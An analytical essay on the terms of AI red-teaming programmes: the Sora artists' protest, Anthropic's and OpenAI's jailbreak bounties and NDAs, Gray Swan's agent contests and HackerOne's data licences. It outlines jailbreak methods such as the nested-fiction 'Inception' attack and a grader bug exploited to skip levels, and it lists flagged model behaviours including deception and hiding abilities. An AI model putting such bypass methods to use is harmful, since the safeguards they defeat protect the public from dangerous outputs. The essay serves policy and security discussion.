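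Many of the other artists with early access to Sora were apparently content. André Allen Anjos, a musician who performs as RAC, had early access and didn't join the protest. He said that most of the artists were "excited about being involved" and that the protesters didn't speak for them. This is consistent with the size of the protest, which involved 20 of the 300 artists, or about 7%. However, an NDA limited what Anjos could say, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024), which cited a Washington Post report. If the others signed the same NDA, their silence is little evidence of whether they were content.

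Some artists did well out of the programme. Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily used Sora to make a short film, *Protopica*, which OpenAI picked for Sora Selects in New York. They later discussed the film at an OpenAI Forum event. OpenAI also screened artists' films for industry executives in New York, Los Angeles and Tokyo. A filmmaker looking for commissions might reasonably prefer a screening for that audience to a modest fee.

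The Tom's Guide reporter, Ryan Morrison, objected for a different reason. He thought early testers should save their criticism of a product until it goes on sale and other people can try it. That seems right for a review of the videos, but less so for a complaint about how a company treats its testers, because they lose most of their leverage after the launch, when the company no longer needs them.

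### Consent, payment and freedom to publish

The open letter combines three complaints that need different remedies. The first is about consent, since the artists had agreed to test a product and ended up promoting it. The other two are that OpenAI didn't pay them and that it decided what they could show. The table compares each complaint with three things OpenAI could have offered.

| Complaint | An NDA | A fee | A share of the credit |
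|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only if it also explained how OpenAI would use the artists' work and names | No | No, and it might have tied their names more closely to the product |
| Payment | No | Yes, if it was large enough | Partly, for artists who win other work through exposure |
| Freedom to publish | No, it would restrict them further | No, though some artists would accept silence at a price | No, if OpenAI still chose what to show |

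The complaint about consent is the weakest. By Elwes' own account, the programme included an optional competition whose winners would promote Sora, and OpenAI had been publishing artists' praise for months. An artist who looked into the programme could have guessed that publicity was part of it. Still, Elwes came to think the programme was mainly promotional, which is different from including an optional competition. OpenAI could easily have added a paragraph to the invitation explaining how it planned to use the artists' names.

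Paying the artists would have addressed their complaint about unpaid work, but it could have worsened their complaint about restrictions on publishing. A paid tester who can't post an unflattering clip looks even more like an advertiser, and vendors that offer cash rewards for jailbreaks have often demanded confidentiality in return.

OpenAI would have had to give up some control to answer the complaint about publishing. It could, for example, have refused approval only on safety grounds, or let the artists show anything they liked after a fixed date. The testers at the 2024 DEF CON event had that freedom, and none seems to have accused Ai2 of using them as puppets, although they had also worked for only a weekend.

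Ownership would have made little difference to OpenAI's control over Sora's videos. The videos probably had no copyright owner, so OpenAI's power to approve them for sharing must have come from the agreement and its ability to switch off access. The protesters declined to answer when Artnet asked whether OpenAI had any legal right to stop them from sharing their outputs.

They were also vague about what they wanted. They hoped OpenAI would become "more open, more artist friendly", and they called for fair compensation, but named no sum and proposed no new terms. This made it easy for OpenAI to reply with a general promise of support.

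### How it ended

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9, 2024, thirteen days after the protest. The leak probably didn't cause the launch, since The Decoder had already mentioned reports that a faster version was coming soon. According to Elwes, the protesters gave up their access and any part in future OpenAI programmes. OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued any of them.

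Sora's launch settled most of the argument over publishing, because critics could now buy a subscription instead of waiting for an invitation. *Here's What Happened When We Prompted Sora With Taglines From Oscar-Winning Documentaries*, by anlen and Cizek, describes a panel of documentary makers who watched the resulting clips and complained that the people were nearly all men and that the scenes of war had no victims. One clip showed a bulldozer losing its shovel in the ground. Under the rules the protesters described, an early tester would have needed OpenAI's permission to share that clip.

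As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not later pay the artists who had tested Sora for free. anlen and Cizek describe the promotional screenings as OpenAI's response to the protest, but the competition behind them had begun before the leak.

There is little sign that OpenAI changed its terms for later testers. In June 2025 it announced a year-long programme with Tribeca (2025) that gave two filmmakers production funding and mentorship. But OpenAI was already funding a few chosen artists before the protest, while hundreds of others tested for free. It had commissioned five filmmakers through Tribeca and supported a resident artist, Alexander Reben.

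OpenAI worked with internal red teamers on the next version of the model, then released it to a limited number of invited users, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. Salaried employees are unlikely to complain about unpaid testing, and they are much less free to publish what they find. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced that it would pay the invited users or limit its right to approve what early testers share. It later withdrew the Sora product, which has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

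## Confidential jailbreak bounties and the demand for open data

A fee alone wouldn't have satisfied the Sora artists, because a paid tester can still lose the right to publish. Jailbreak bounties pay testers on roughly those terms. Like other bug bounties, they pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests instead of just one, and both make testers sign an NDA. The best-known objection came from Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous jailbreaker who refused to compete for Anthropic's prize money in February 2025 unless the company opened the data it was collecting.

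### Anthropic's week-long challenge

The contest tested Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content (it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas), has Claude generate many example conversations from the list, and trains the filters on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

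Anthropic had already offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for jailbreaking a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and let the public attack it from February 3 to 10, 2025.

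The public version had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Claude served as the automated grader, checking whether each answer was detailed enough to pass by comparing it with one from a model that had no safeguards.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's entry borderline, because the jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on feeding the model parts of the last answer. The other two, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, had used several jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, the bounty platform that ran the contest with Anthropic.

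Both companies report 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, which Anthropic estimates took about 3,700 hours. Those figures exclude everyone who failed the first level. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the full totals as 13,960 people, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours, although many of the extra chats were probably casual attempts.

### Pliny asks for the data

Pliny, who is known for publishing jailbreaks of new models soon after their release, described the contest in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode with disguised voices. Pliny got through about four levels with a modified version of an old jailbreak, and then the website failed to show a new question. Pliny resubmitted the previous answer, the grader accepted it, and the same thing happened at every level up to the final screen. VentureBeat also reported that a bug had let testers, including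 Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model.

Pliny posted a video of the bug. By Pliny's account, Anthropic replied that it had fixed the problem, that its servers showed no winner so far, and that everyone was welcome to keep trying. Pliny was back at the first level, saw little reason to start again for nothing, and asked whether Anthropic would at least open-source the dataset it was "farming from the community for free".

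Anthropic launched the contest without a prize and added one on February 5. Pliny had expected this and had already said that only open data would be enough. The contest ended without a data release, and Pliny left the bounty to others.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the demand for data in public. On February 9, while the contest was running, Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at the company, posted that someone had broken through all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (reproduced in The Decoder, 2025).

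One of the podcast's hosts thought Leike had changed the rules by asking for the same jailbreak on every level. This seems unfair, because VentureBeat described the task that way on the day the contest opened. Pliny's own complaint was better, because it's hard to say what counts as one jailbreak when it takes several turns of conversation and its wording changes with each question. Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Senft-Grupp's entry.

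Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Tagliabue won the smaller prize, and Ismailov and Asanova won the larger one. Anthropic then decided to pay the other two entrants another $25,000, bringing the total to $55,000. The podcast notes mention a "$30k bounty", the sum of the two original prizes, while Pliny remembered the reward as either $30,000 or $20,000.

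The payout works out to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, or at most $5.50 an hour if everyone who tried is included. Five people received all of it. Pliny argued, partly on behalf of the others, that Anthropic doesn't have enough researchers to explore everything a model might do, so it relies on the public, who deserve to see the results of their work.

Anthropic said at the start that the demo would let it gather data, and at the end it thanked the participants for data it called "invaluable". But it hadn't promised to share the data, so Pliny couldn't accuse the company of breaking its word. Pliny was asking for better terms while Anthropic still wanted skilled people to take part.

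Few testers can hold out like this. Pliny belongs to BT6, a group of 28 hackers who, according to the podcast's notes, aren't interested in work if they can't open-source the data. John V, another member, was less strict in the interview itself, saying, "We're open source up until we can't be." Some companies withdraw the offer when the group asks for open data, John V said, and the group will accept secrecy if the alternative is never working with the newest technology.

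### What Anthropic's bounty terms require

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, starting with people from its earlier programme. It has since made the bounty permanent and raised the maximum again. The details below come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* as it appeared online in May 2026.

Anyone can apply through HackerOne. Anthropic gives accepted applicants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the filters switched on, which they may use only for authorised red teaming. This access has value in itself because Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid jailbreaking without prior authorisation.

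Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak" that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. In 2025 it promised prizes only to the first entrants to succeed, but this reward is also open to later finders whose jailbreak is new. A tester who finds something Anthropic already knows about may get nothing, and usually can't check whether it was known. Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether the model has revealed enough, and sets the amount with an internal grading rubric. Because Anthropic alone applies these standards, HackerOne's mediators can't do much about a disputed reward.

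Every participant has to sign an NDA. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not reveal:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, including "even resolved ones"
- the test questions
- details of the filters and other safeguards
- information about the models under test
- who else is taking part
- anything else related to the programme.

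The phrase about resolved jailbreaks is the largest departure from coordinated disclosure, because finders still need Anthropic's permission to publish after a jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic also sets no end date for confidentiality and no deadline for answering a request to publish. Read literally, the last item would even stop winners from announcing that they had won, although Anthropic would presumably allow that if asked, since it published the names of the 2025 winners itself.

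Anthropic has much more freedom. Under the final clause, everything participants submit "may be used, stored, shared, and/or published by Anthropic indefinitely" for safety research, model development and related purposes, with no further obligation to them. Submissions include anything they type into Anthropic's products in connection with the programme, so the clause covers failed attempts as well as formally reported jailbreaks.

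The clause works as a licence, since it says nothing about transferring ownership. A tester who writes a long, original prompt probably still owns the copyright but can't publish the prompt. Anthropic can publish it without paying for it or naming its author. HackerOne has its own terms on what it may do with submissions. With Anthropic's API customers, the duty of confidentiality is reversed, and the company has to keep their prompts confidential.

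Researchers who sign the NDA and submit a universal jailbreak to the bounty need permission to write about it, so those who already have one should consider publication before they apply. They can instead use a separate form, described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, to report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started its own series with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It then offered bounties for two later models in *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the series into a permanent private programme that covers GPT-5.6 and later models (OpenAI, 2026).

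| Bounty | Test | Main rewards | What the NDA covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10 biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to answer everything with several jailbreaks | Prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | 10 biology and chemistry questions, without triggering moderation | The same | The same |
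| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | The same |
| OpenAI's permanent programme, July 2026 | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic's permanent programme, May 2026 | A set of biology questions | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Everything except the programme's existence and the tester's own participation |

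The July 2026 announcement mentions only that successful applicants "will sign a NDA", and OpenAI hadn't changed that wording by the end of October. The agreement is probably much like the earlier ones, because people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty didn't need to apply again.

OpenAI's earlier wording covers almost everything a tester could talk about. "Findings" includes the fact that a model failed, so a tester who succeeded on all the questions couldn't tell a journalist, even without describing the method. "Communications" includes messages between the tester and OpenAI, so the tester would have no right to show them to anyone, even if the company rejected a good report or took six months to answer it.

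The first three bounties also reserved the top prize for the first person to succeed. A tester who later found a different universal jailbreak might receive a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, but was bound by the same confidentiality terms as the winner. The July announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", which leaves open whether a second finder would get the full amount.

OpenAI pays considerably more for some conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks. Its separate security bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Jailbreak hunters accept very broad secrecy for less than a third of that sum, which suggests that secrecy isn't what makes a finding expensive. The two maximums aren't directly comparable, though, since a serious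 break-in could expose customers' data.

### How far the danger justifies silence

Vendors have a good argument for keeping these jailbreaks secret. A universal jailbreak can be copied by someone who couldn't have invented it. VentureBeat quotes a warning that such methods "could allow non-experts to execute complex scientific processes". In these programmes, a successful transcript also contains the dangerous answer, which remains unsafe to publish even after the jailbreak is fixed.

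Jailbreaks are slow to repair and often work on several companies' models, so a tester who published on day 90 might be handing out a working method for all of them. Publishing the test questions would also let testers prepare for those questions specifically, so the vendor would learn less about whether a jailbreak was universal.

Pliny rejects most of this, and in the podcast called tying guardrails to safety a waste of time, because an experienced attacker refused by one model will quickly switch to another. One of the hosts compared guardrails to airport pat-downs, which mainly show that somebody has done something.

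That may be right about experienced attackers, but vendors are at least as worried about inexperienced ones, who have the most to gain from a ready-made template. Switching models also helps an attacker only if the second model can supply as much information as the first. Anthropic's contest is some evidence that filters make a difference. Only four of the 13,960 entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, although many of the others probably didn't try very hard.

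A better objection to long secrecy comes from Anthropic's policy on flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) announced that from January 1, 2027, Anthropic would normally wait 30 days before disclosing serious flaws and 45 days before disclosing others, down from 90. The company's reason was that AI has made it much easier for someone else to find the same bug, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for months.

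If the same is true of jailbreaks, an NDA mostly silences the one finder who was willing to tell the vendor, while others find the same jailbreak on their own. Nobody outside the vendors can measure how often this happens, because the vendors hold the reports. The comparison with software is also limited, because a software maintainer can usually write a patch. For software flaws that take longer to fix, Anthropic makes exceptions and agrees a timetable with the vendor. It could do the same for testers who report jailbreaks, but its bounty terms offer no timetable.

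The danger also doesn't justify keeping everything the NDAs cover secret. A transcript with instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret, but it's much harder to see the harm in a tester disclosing that a vendor took four months to reply or paid for three universal jailbreaks in a year. Those facts would help the public judge the safeguards without helping anyone get past them.

### What other people can't learn

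The first problem with secrecy is that nobody can check the vendor's account of a test. Pliny complained that Anthropic's grader had produced many false positives and false negatives, and compared it to an arcade game with a broken sensor. Anthropic reviewed the records and found a much smaller problem. The grader had refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. A better-equipped rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

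Both accounts could be true. A grader that misjudges an answer may misjudge it again on a second run, so the 0.26% figure could exclude many of the errors Pliny had in mind. Researchers with the transcripts could settle the matter by grading a sample themselves. The transcripts deal with chemical weapons, so Anthropic would have to choose those researchers carefully, but it wouldn't have to publish anything.

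Confidentiality also harms other vendors, whose models may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, has published a notice about two jailbreaks that work on several companies' models with almost the same wording. One, which its finder named Inception, places one fictional scenario inside another. It affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek, among others.

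If the researcher had discovered Inception inside Anthropic's bounty, the NDA would have stopped them from warning the other companies without permission. Anthropic's terms would have allowed it to pass on the warning but not required it to. The researcher would have faced the same problem with OpenAI. Because they went to CERT/CC instead, every affected company could learn about the weakness. The public notice describes the method only in outline.

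Later events are a good argument against the clause on resolved jailbreaks. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, a researcher who worked with the Carnegie Mellon team reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher tried Inception again with the same prompts, and it still worked on Claude. The researcher complained that Anthropic hadn't replied to reports about this.

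This account is second-hand and gives only one side. Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak in one model and seen it return in a later one, and its strictest filters target a narrower set of dangers than the researcher tested. Even so, the researcher could go public only because they were not bound by a bounty NDA. Had the report gone through Anthropic's programme, Anthropic could have called the problem "resolved" and the tester would not have been allowed to dispute it publicly. When Anthropic itself reports a flaw to someone else and gets no reply, its new policy is to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days.

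The third drawback is that participants can't get public credit for what they find, which matters most early in a career. A security researcher can usually point to a list of published flaws, but someone who has broken Claude's biology filters can say only that they took part in the programme. Academics are worse off, because a finding they can't publish is of little use in a job application. Bounties may make up for this, but only for the participants who win them.

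Testers who dislike these terms often have no alternative. In 2025 Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The policies generally covered problems such as unauthorised access to data, but often excluded jailbreaks. Of the 264 vendors, 46 clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 were silent about them and 103 were restrictive. A vendor that pays for jailbreaks under an NDA is therefore doing more than most of the industry, which makes it harder for testers to negotiate better terms.

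### Who gains from a bounty

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, a 2024 paper by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, presents an economic model of ordinary software in which bounties benefit vendors even when the rewards look generous. A vendor decides when to release a product and whether to run a bounty. Ethical hackers look for flaws to report to the vendor, and malicious hackers look for flaws to exploit, so the two groups are in effect racing to find each flaw first.

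A higher reward makes the ethical hackers work harder, which improves their chance of finding a severe flaw first and raises the vendor's expected profit. It also lets the vendor release the product earlier and with more flaws, because outsiders will help catch them later.

In the model, the vendor also has a reason to limit the number of testers. The best number of ethical hackers to invite depends only on how many malicious hackers the vendor expects, and is always smaller than that number. The invitation lists and application forms that Anthropic and OpenAI use are consistent with this, although both companies would probably say they vet testers because the material is dangerous.

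Jailbreak bounties may favour vendors even more than ordinary bug bounties do. A software vendor gains little from a hacker's failed search for a bug, but failed jailbreaks show which attacks people try and can serve as training examples for a filter. Anthropic received more than 800,000 chats in February 2025 for $55,000, or less than seven cents each. If a vendor keeps such a collection private, its competitors would need to run their own contests to get similar data.

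Testers can read the terms and decline, so these conditions don't make the bargain a bad one for them. But the payment is a poor answer to Pliny's complaint, because it compensates a few people for their successful jailbreaks while the vendor keeps the data private.

### Whether delayed or partial release would satisfy both sides

Pliny's demand for open data was more moderate than it first sounded. In the podcast, Pliny said that the data could be released after a delay, and had no objection to keeping a dataset from a direct enemy. That leaves room for a compromise with a vendor whose main concern is safety.

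The simplest compromise would be a fixed publication date, such as six months after the report. If the date depended on the repair, the vendor would control it. The Inception case also shows that a "resolved" status is too unreliable to determine when the delay begins. A delay works well for jailbreaks that reveal something embarrassing or mildly harmful, but it does little for biology jailbreaks, whose answers will be as dangerous in six months as they are now.

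Partial release deals with that problem better. Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI models, began publishing its disclosures as a weekly dataset in 2026 (Thal, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, 2026). Most entries give the type of flaw, the affected model, a summary of the risk and the researcher's name. A small number, which 0DIN has approved for full release, also include the prompts, the model's responses and patterns for detecting the attack. The dataset's CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they give credit.

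The first tier would almost completely solve the problem of credit, with very little downside for Anthropic and OpenAI. A line saying that a named researcher found a universal jailbreak in a particular model gives an attacker nothing to copy. It would also give other vendors some warning. They would need the prompt to test their own models, but they could get it privately through a body like CERT/CC.

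Replication is harder because it needs the full transcripts. For dangerous subjects, the only realistic solution is to let a few outside researchers see the transcripts under an NDA that lets them publish their conclusions. Pliny would probably find this inadequate, since it gives ordinary users nothing to learn from.

Organisers can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a harmless target. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, players tried to extract a secret that other teams had told a model to protect. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* records that the chat interface warned everyone that the organisers might open-source their conversations. The transcripts contained nothing hazardous, and the organisers later released the data under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

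Even if Anthropic had agreed with Pliny, it would have found its 2025 data harder to release afterwards than if it had planned to do so from the start. It would have had to remove the chemistry, check for personal information and consider what participants had expected when they wrote their prompts. If it had announced on the first day that it would release data, and had included some levels about harmless secrets, it could have released at least those levels in full. But a jailbreak that works on harmless secrets may fail against a filter for chemical weapons, so Anthropic would still have needed the dangerous questions to learn what it most wanted to know.

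### The contest that accepted Pliny's condition

Pliny eventually got open data from the organiser of HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition. The entries to its first edition had been published as an anonymised dataset. Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024) reports that this edition had more than 600,000 prompts and over $35,000 in prizes. The second edition, HackAPrompt 2.0, offered $100,000 and had several specialised tracks, one of which Pliny agreed to help with.

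Pliny told Latent Space that the only condition was that the organisers open-source the dataset. Pliny said they had, and that there was a lot of data, but couldn't remember how much and didn't mention a licence. Anyone who wants to use the prompts in a product would need to check the licence.

HackAPrompt could agree to this more easily than Anthropic because it already published its data and had no model of its own whose weaknesses the prompts would expose. It also had more to gain from Pliny, who could draw players from a chat server with about 40,000 members. Anthropic's contest, by contrast, attracted almost 14,000 people and produced a universal jailbreak after Pliny had left.

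## Competition hosts, bounty platforms and the reuse of attack data

HackAPrompt's organiser was willing to open its data, but other organisers depend on money or access from the companies whose models they test, and some sell security products themselves. These organisers gather attacks by many testers on many companies' models, a collection that no single vendor has. Vendors want it to fix their models, governments to measure risk, and other businesses to check their own systems.

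Testers know roughly what an intermediary will pay them, but they can much less easily predict where their prompts will end up. Prompts are easy to copy, so one that helps a vendor this year could go into a security product three years from now.

### Gray Swan's contest for attacking agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests on its Arena website and sells security services to businesses. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it ran a contest whose main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). The targets were agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as answer questions.

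Gray Swan and UK AISI described the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The contest had 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the tester had to make it reveal another patient's records. In another, the tester had to make the agent sell insulin at ten times the legal price. The patients and the insulin were fictional, so most of these transcripts would be much safer to publish than the biology jailbreaks that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for.

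An automated judge first assessed each attempt. Testers who disagreed could appeal to UK AISI, whose staff reviewed disputed cases by hand, and the US AI Safety Institute served as co-judge. That made the judging more independent than in a vendor's own bounty.

According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people shared $171,800 in prize money. That is less than ten cents per attempt, or about $2.80 per successful attempt. The top ten testers took almost a third of the money and got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. The leaderboard credited them under names they chose, so they could show the result to future employers.

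### Who received the attacks

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs co-sponsored the contest. In return, Gray Swan wrote, they "get the full attack dataset", which they could use to build tests for their next models. Taken literally, this means Anthropic received the attacks on OpenAI's models as well as those on its own. Under those terms, several vendors learn at once about a weakness they have in common, which doesn't happen with a confidential bounty. But a company that builds agents and didn't sponsor the contest wouldn't learn about it this way.

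In announcing the results, Gray Swan didn't say who owns the prompts, though the entry terms presumably cover this. Ownership would be of limited use to testers anyway, because even those who kept the copyright in a long, original prompt would find it hard to control copies that several labs already had.

The labs also had some influence over what the public learned. During the contest, the models had codenames such as Polaris and Vega so that testers didn't know which one they were attacking. Gray Swan then published a ranking that identified 15 of the 22 models and left the other seven anonymous at the labs' request. The paper lists models from Google DeepMind and Amazon among those tested, but none of the 15 came from either company, so all of their models in the contest must be among the seven.

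Gray Swan named the three lowest-ranked models, two from Meta and one from Mistral. Anyone can download these models, so an organiser can test them without the companies' cooperation, and the companies have little to bargain with if they want anonymity. They may also never have asked for it.

The ranking was anonymous, but the later paper names Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and reports that one reusable attack worked on 58% of the behaviours tested with that model.

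### What the paper released and withheld

The researchers built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, from the successful attacks. They took up to five good attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, for a total of 4,700, or about one in 13 of the successes. They planned to release the "test cases" but keep a private leaderboard. It seems that outsiders would get the scenarios, while Gray Swan and its partners would keep most of the attacks. The paper prints a few attacks as examples.

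*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the risk of misuse as one of two reasons for keeping the leaderboard private, and the results support it well. Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and some templates worked on many tasks once the tester swapped in a new request, so someone with no skill could copy them.

The other reason for keeping the attacks secret is to prevent overfitting, where a vendor trains its model against the particular attacks in a test. The model's score then improves even though slightly different attacks would still succeed. This worry is sensible, but secrecy does little to prevent overfitting here because the sponsoring labs already had the full dataset. They could train on it, and independent researchers couldn't check whether they had.

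Gray Swan's plan to add new attacks from future contests is a better remedy, because nobody can train a model on them in advance. The plan would also keep the benchmark dependent on Gray Swan and its supply of testers.

People without the data have to rely on the figures the organisers choose to calculate, which can give very different impressions. In Gray Swan's ranking, the most robust model was a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and attacks on it succeeded in only 1.47% of conversations. In the paper, most models broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. Both results are correct. The ranking averages over everyone's attempts, including beginners', whereas the paper measures what happens when an attacker keeps trying attacks that have already worked somewhere. The second figure matters more to a business deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer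 records, but nobody can work it out from the ranking.

### Why governments want the data

In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a later Gray Swan contest that it had helped to analyse. The contest focused on prompt injection through sources such as emails, websites and code. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and at least one succeeded against each model.

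CAISI argues that contests test a model's defences more realistically than a fixed set of attacks, which soon becomes outdated. Models grow resistant to the known attacks, while real attackers, like people competing for a prize, keep inventing new ones and tailoring them to a particular target.

CAISI also thinks comparisons between models can help users choose one, since the models in this contest differed sharply and the more capable ones weren't always safer. This is a good argument against anonymizing the models, because users can't choose from a ranking that doesn't name them.

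CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and expected to receive data from the contest, including participants' attack strategies, which it planned to use to improve its own security tests. Some testers might be glad to help a government agency and others might object, so the entry page is the right place to tell them that the agency will receive their data.

### OpenAI's challenge on Kaggle

In August 2025, OpenAI sponsored a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The target was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models it had just released for anyone to download. OpenAI offered $500,000, almost three times Gray Swan's prize pool, for flaws that nobody had reported before, such as ways the model deceives its users, cheats at a task or hides its abilities during a test.

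OpenAI had much less control over this testing than it has over attacks on ChatGPT. Testers could run the model on their own computers, so OpenAI had no complete log of their failed attempts and no account to suspend. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows people to use and modify it freely. A tester who disliked the contest could publish a flaw without entering.

There was also little reason to delay publication while OpenAI worked on a fix. Once OpenAI had released the model, it could no longer enforce safeguards on other people's copies or take them back, as Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*.

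When OpenAI launched the challenge, it said it would publish a report and release an evaluation dataset based on the findings that the judges validated. Kaggle suits a plan like this because each competition's rules set the licence that winners must grant, so the sponsor can settle the terms of publication before anyone submits a prompt.

Jen Weedon, who had led red teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed the challenge but criticized several aspects of its format. OpenAI asked for new flaws without making clear which ones it already knew about or how it had addressed them. An entrant could spend days on a flaw that the judges would reject as already known. A public dataset would help, but only for people entering the next contest.

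Weedon also wanted to know how OpenAI chose which risks to fix, and whether the findings led to "meaningful changes or merely documentation". A dataset of the testers' findings can't show this, because it doesn't record what OpenAI did afterwards. Weedon suggested a more detailed transparency report, which would be useful to the public and to testers, who may want to know whether their findings made any difference even if they were paid for them.

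Weedon also complained that the focus on dramatic, hypothetical attacks could draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. That focus is easier to defend, since a contest has to choose some subject and OpenAI can study other harms in other ways. But by choosing the categories before testing begins, a sponsor decides which findings can win money, and therefore which ones most people will look for.

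### What HackerOne may do with a report

Bounty platforms collect reports for years, while a contest ends after a few weeks. HackerOne handles reports for client companies, including submissions to Anthropic's jailbreak bounty. Most of the reports concern ordinary software, but the same platform terms apply to jailbreaks.

Testers grant HackerOne a perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free and transferable licence to what they submit, but HackerOne doesn't claim to own it. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions 2025* (2025) let the company use submissions to provide its services and, within its confidentiality rules, to improve them. The *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 11, 2026, allow use "for our business purposes, including to provide and develop our products or services". The licence now also covers anything a tester makes available through the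 platform, rather than only what the tester makes available to a client.

The client gets a similar licence, although the 2026 version limits it to use in connection with HackerOne's services. Someone who submits a jailbreak to Anthropic through HackerOne therefore lets both companies use it for free. Under HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2026), the client also owns any summary report that HackerOne compiles from submissions, and the client's programme policy overrides HackerOne's default disclosure rules.

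HackerOne also bars testers from using its platform to build a competing product, but it does not promise to stay out of the testers' line of work. This became contentious when the company started selling tests carried out by AI.

### The objection to AI training

In early 2026 HackerOne launched Agentic PTaaS, a service in which AI agents and human experts try to break into a client's systems with permission. Researchers asked whether HackerOne had trained the agents on their old reports. If it had, the researchers would have helped build their own competitors with no payment beyond the original bounties.

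HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that the company does not train generative AI models on researchers' submissions or clients' confidential data, either itself or through other companies. SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, which summarises a report in The Register, adds that the rival platforms Intigriti and Bugcrowd said they don't use researchers' data for training.

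The researchers had good reason to ask, because HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024) expressly allowed the company to use confidential information "to train AI models", as long as this didn't reveal it to unauthorised people. Joel Margolis, a bug hunter since 2017, complained that HackerOne first advertised its Continuous Testing product as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and clients' earlier bounty findings. He said the co-founders withdrew this claim only after researchers protested.

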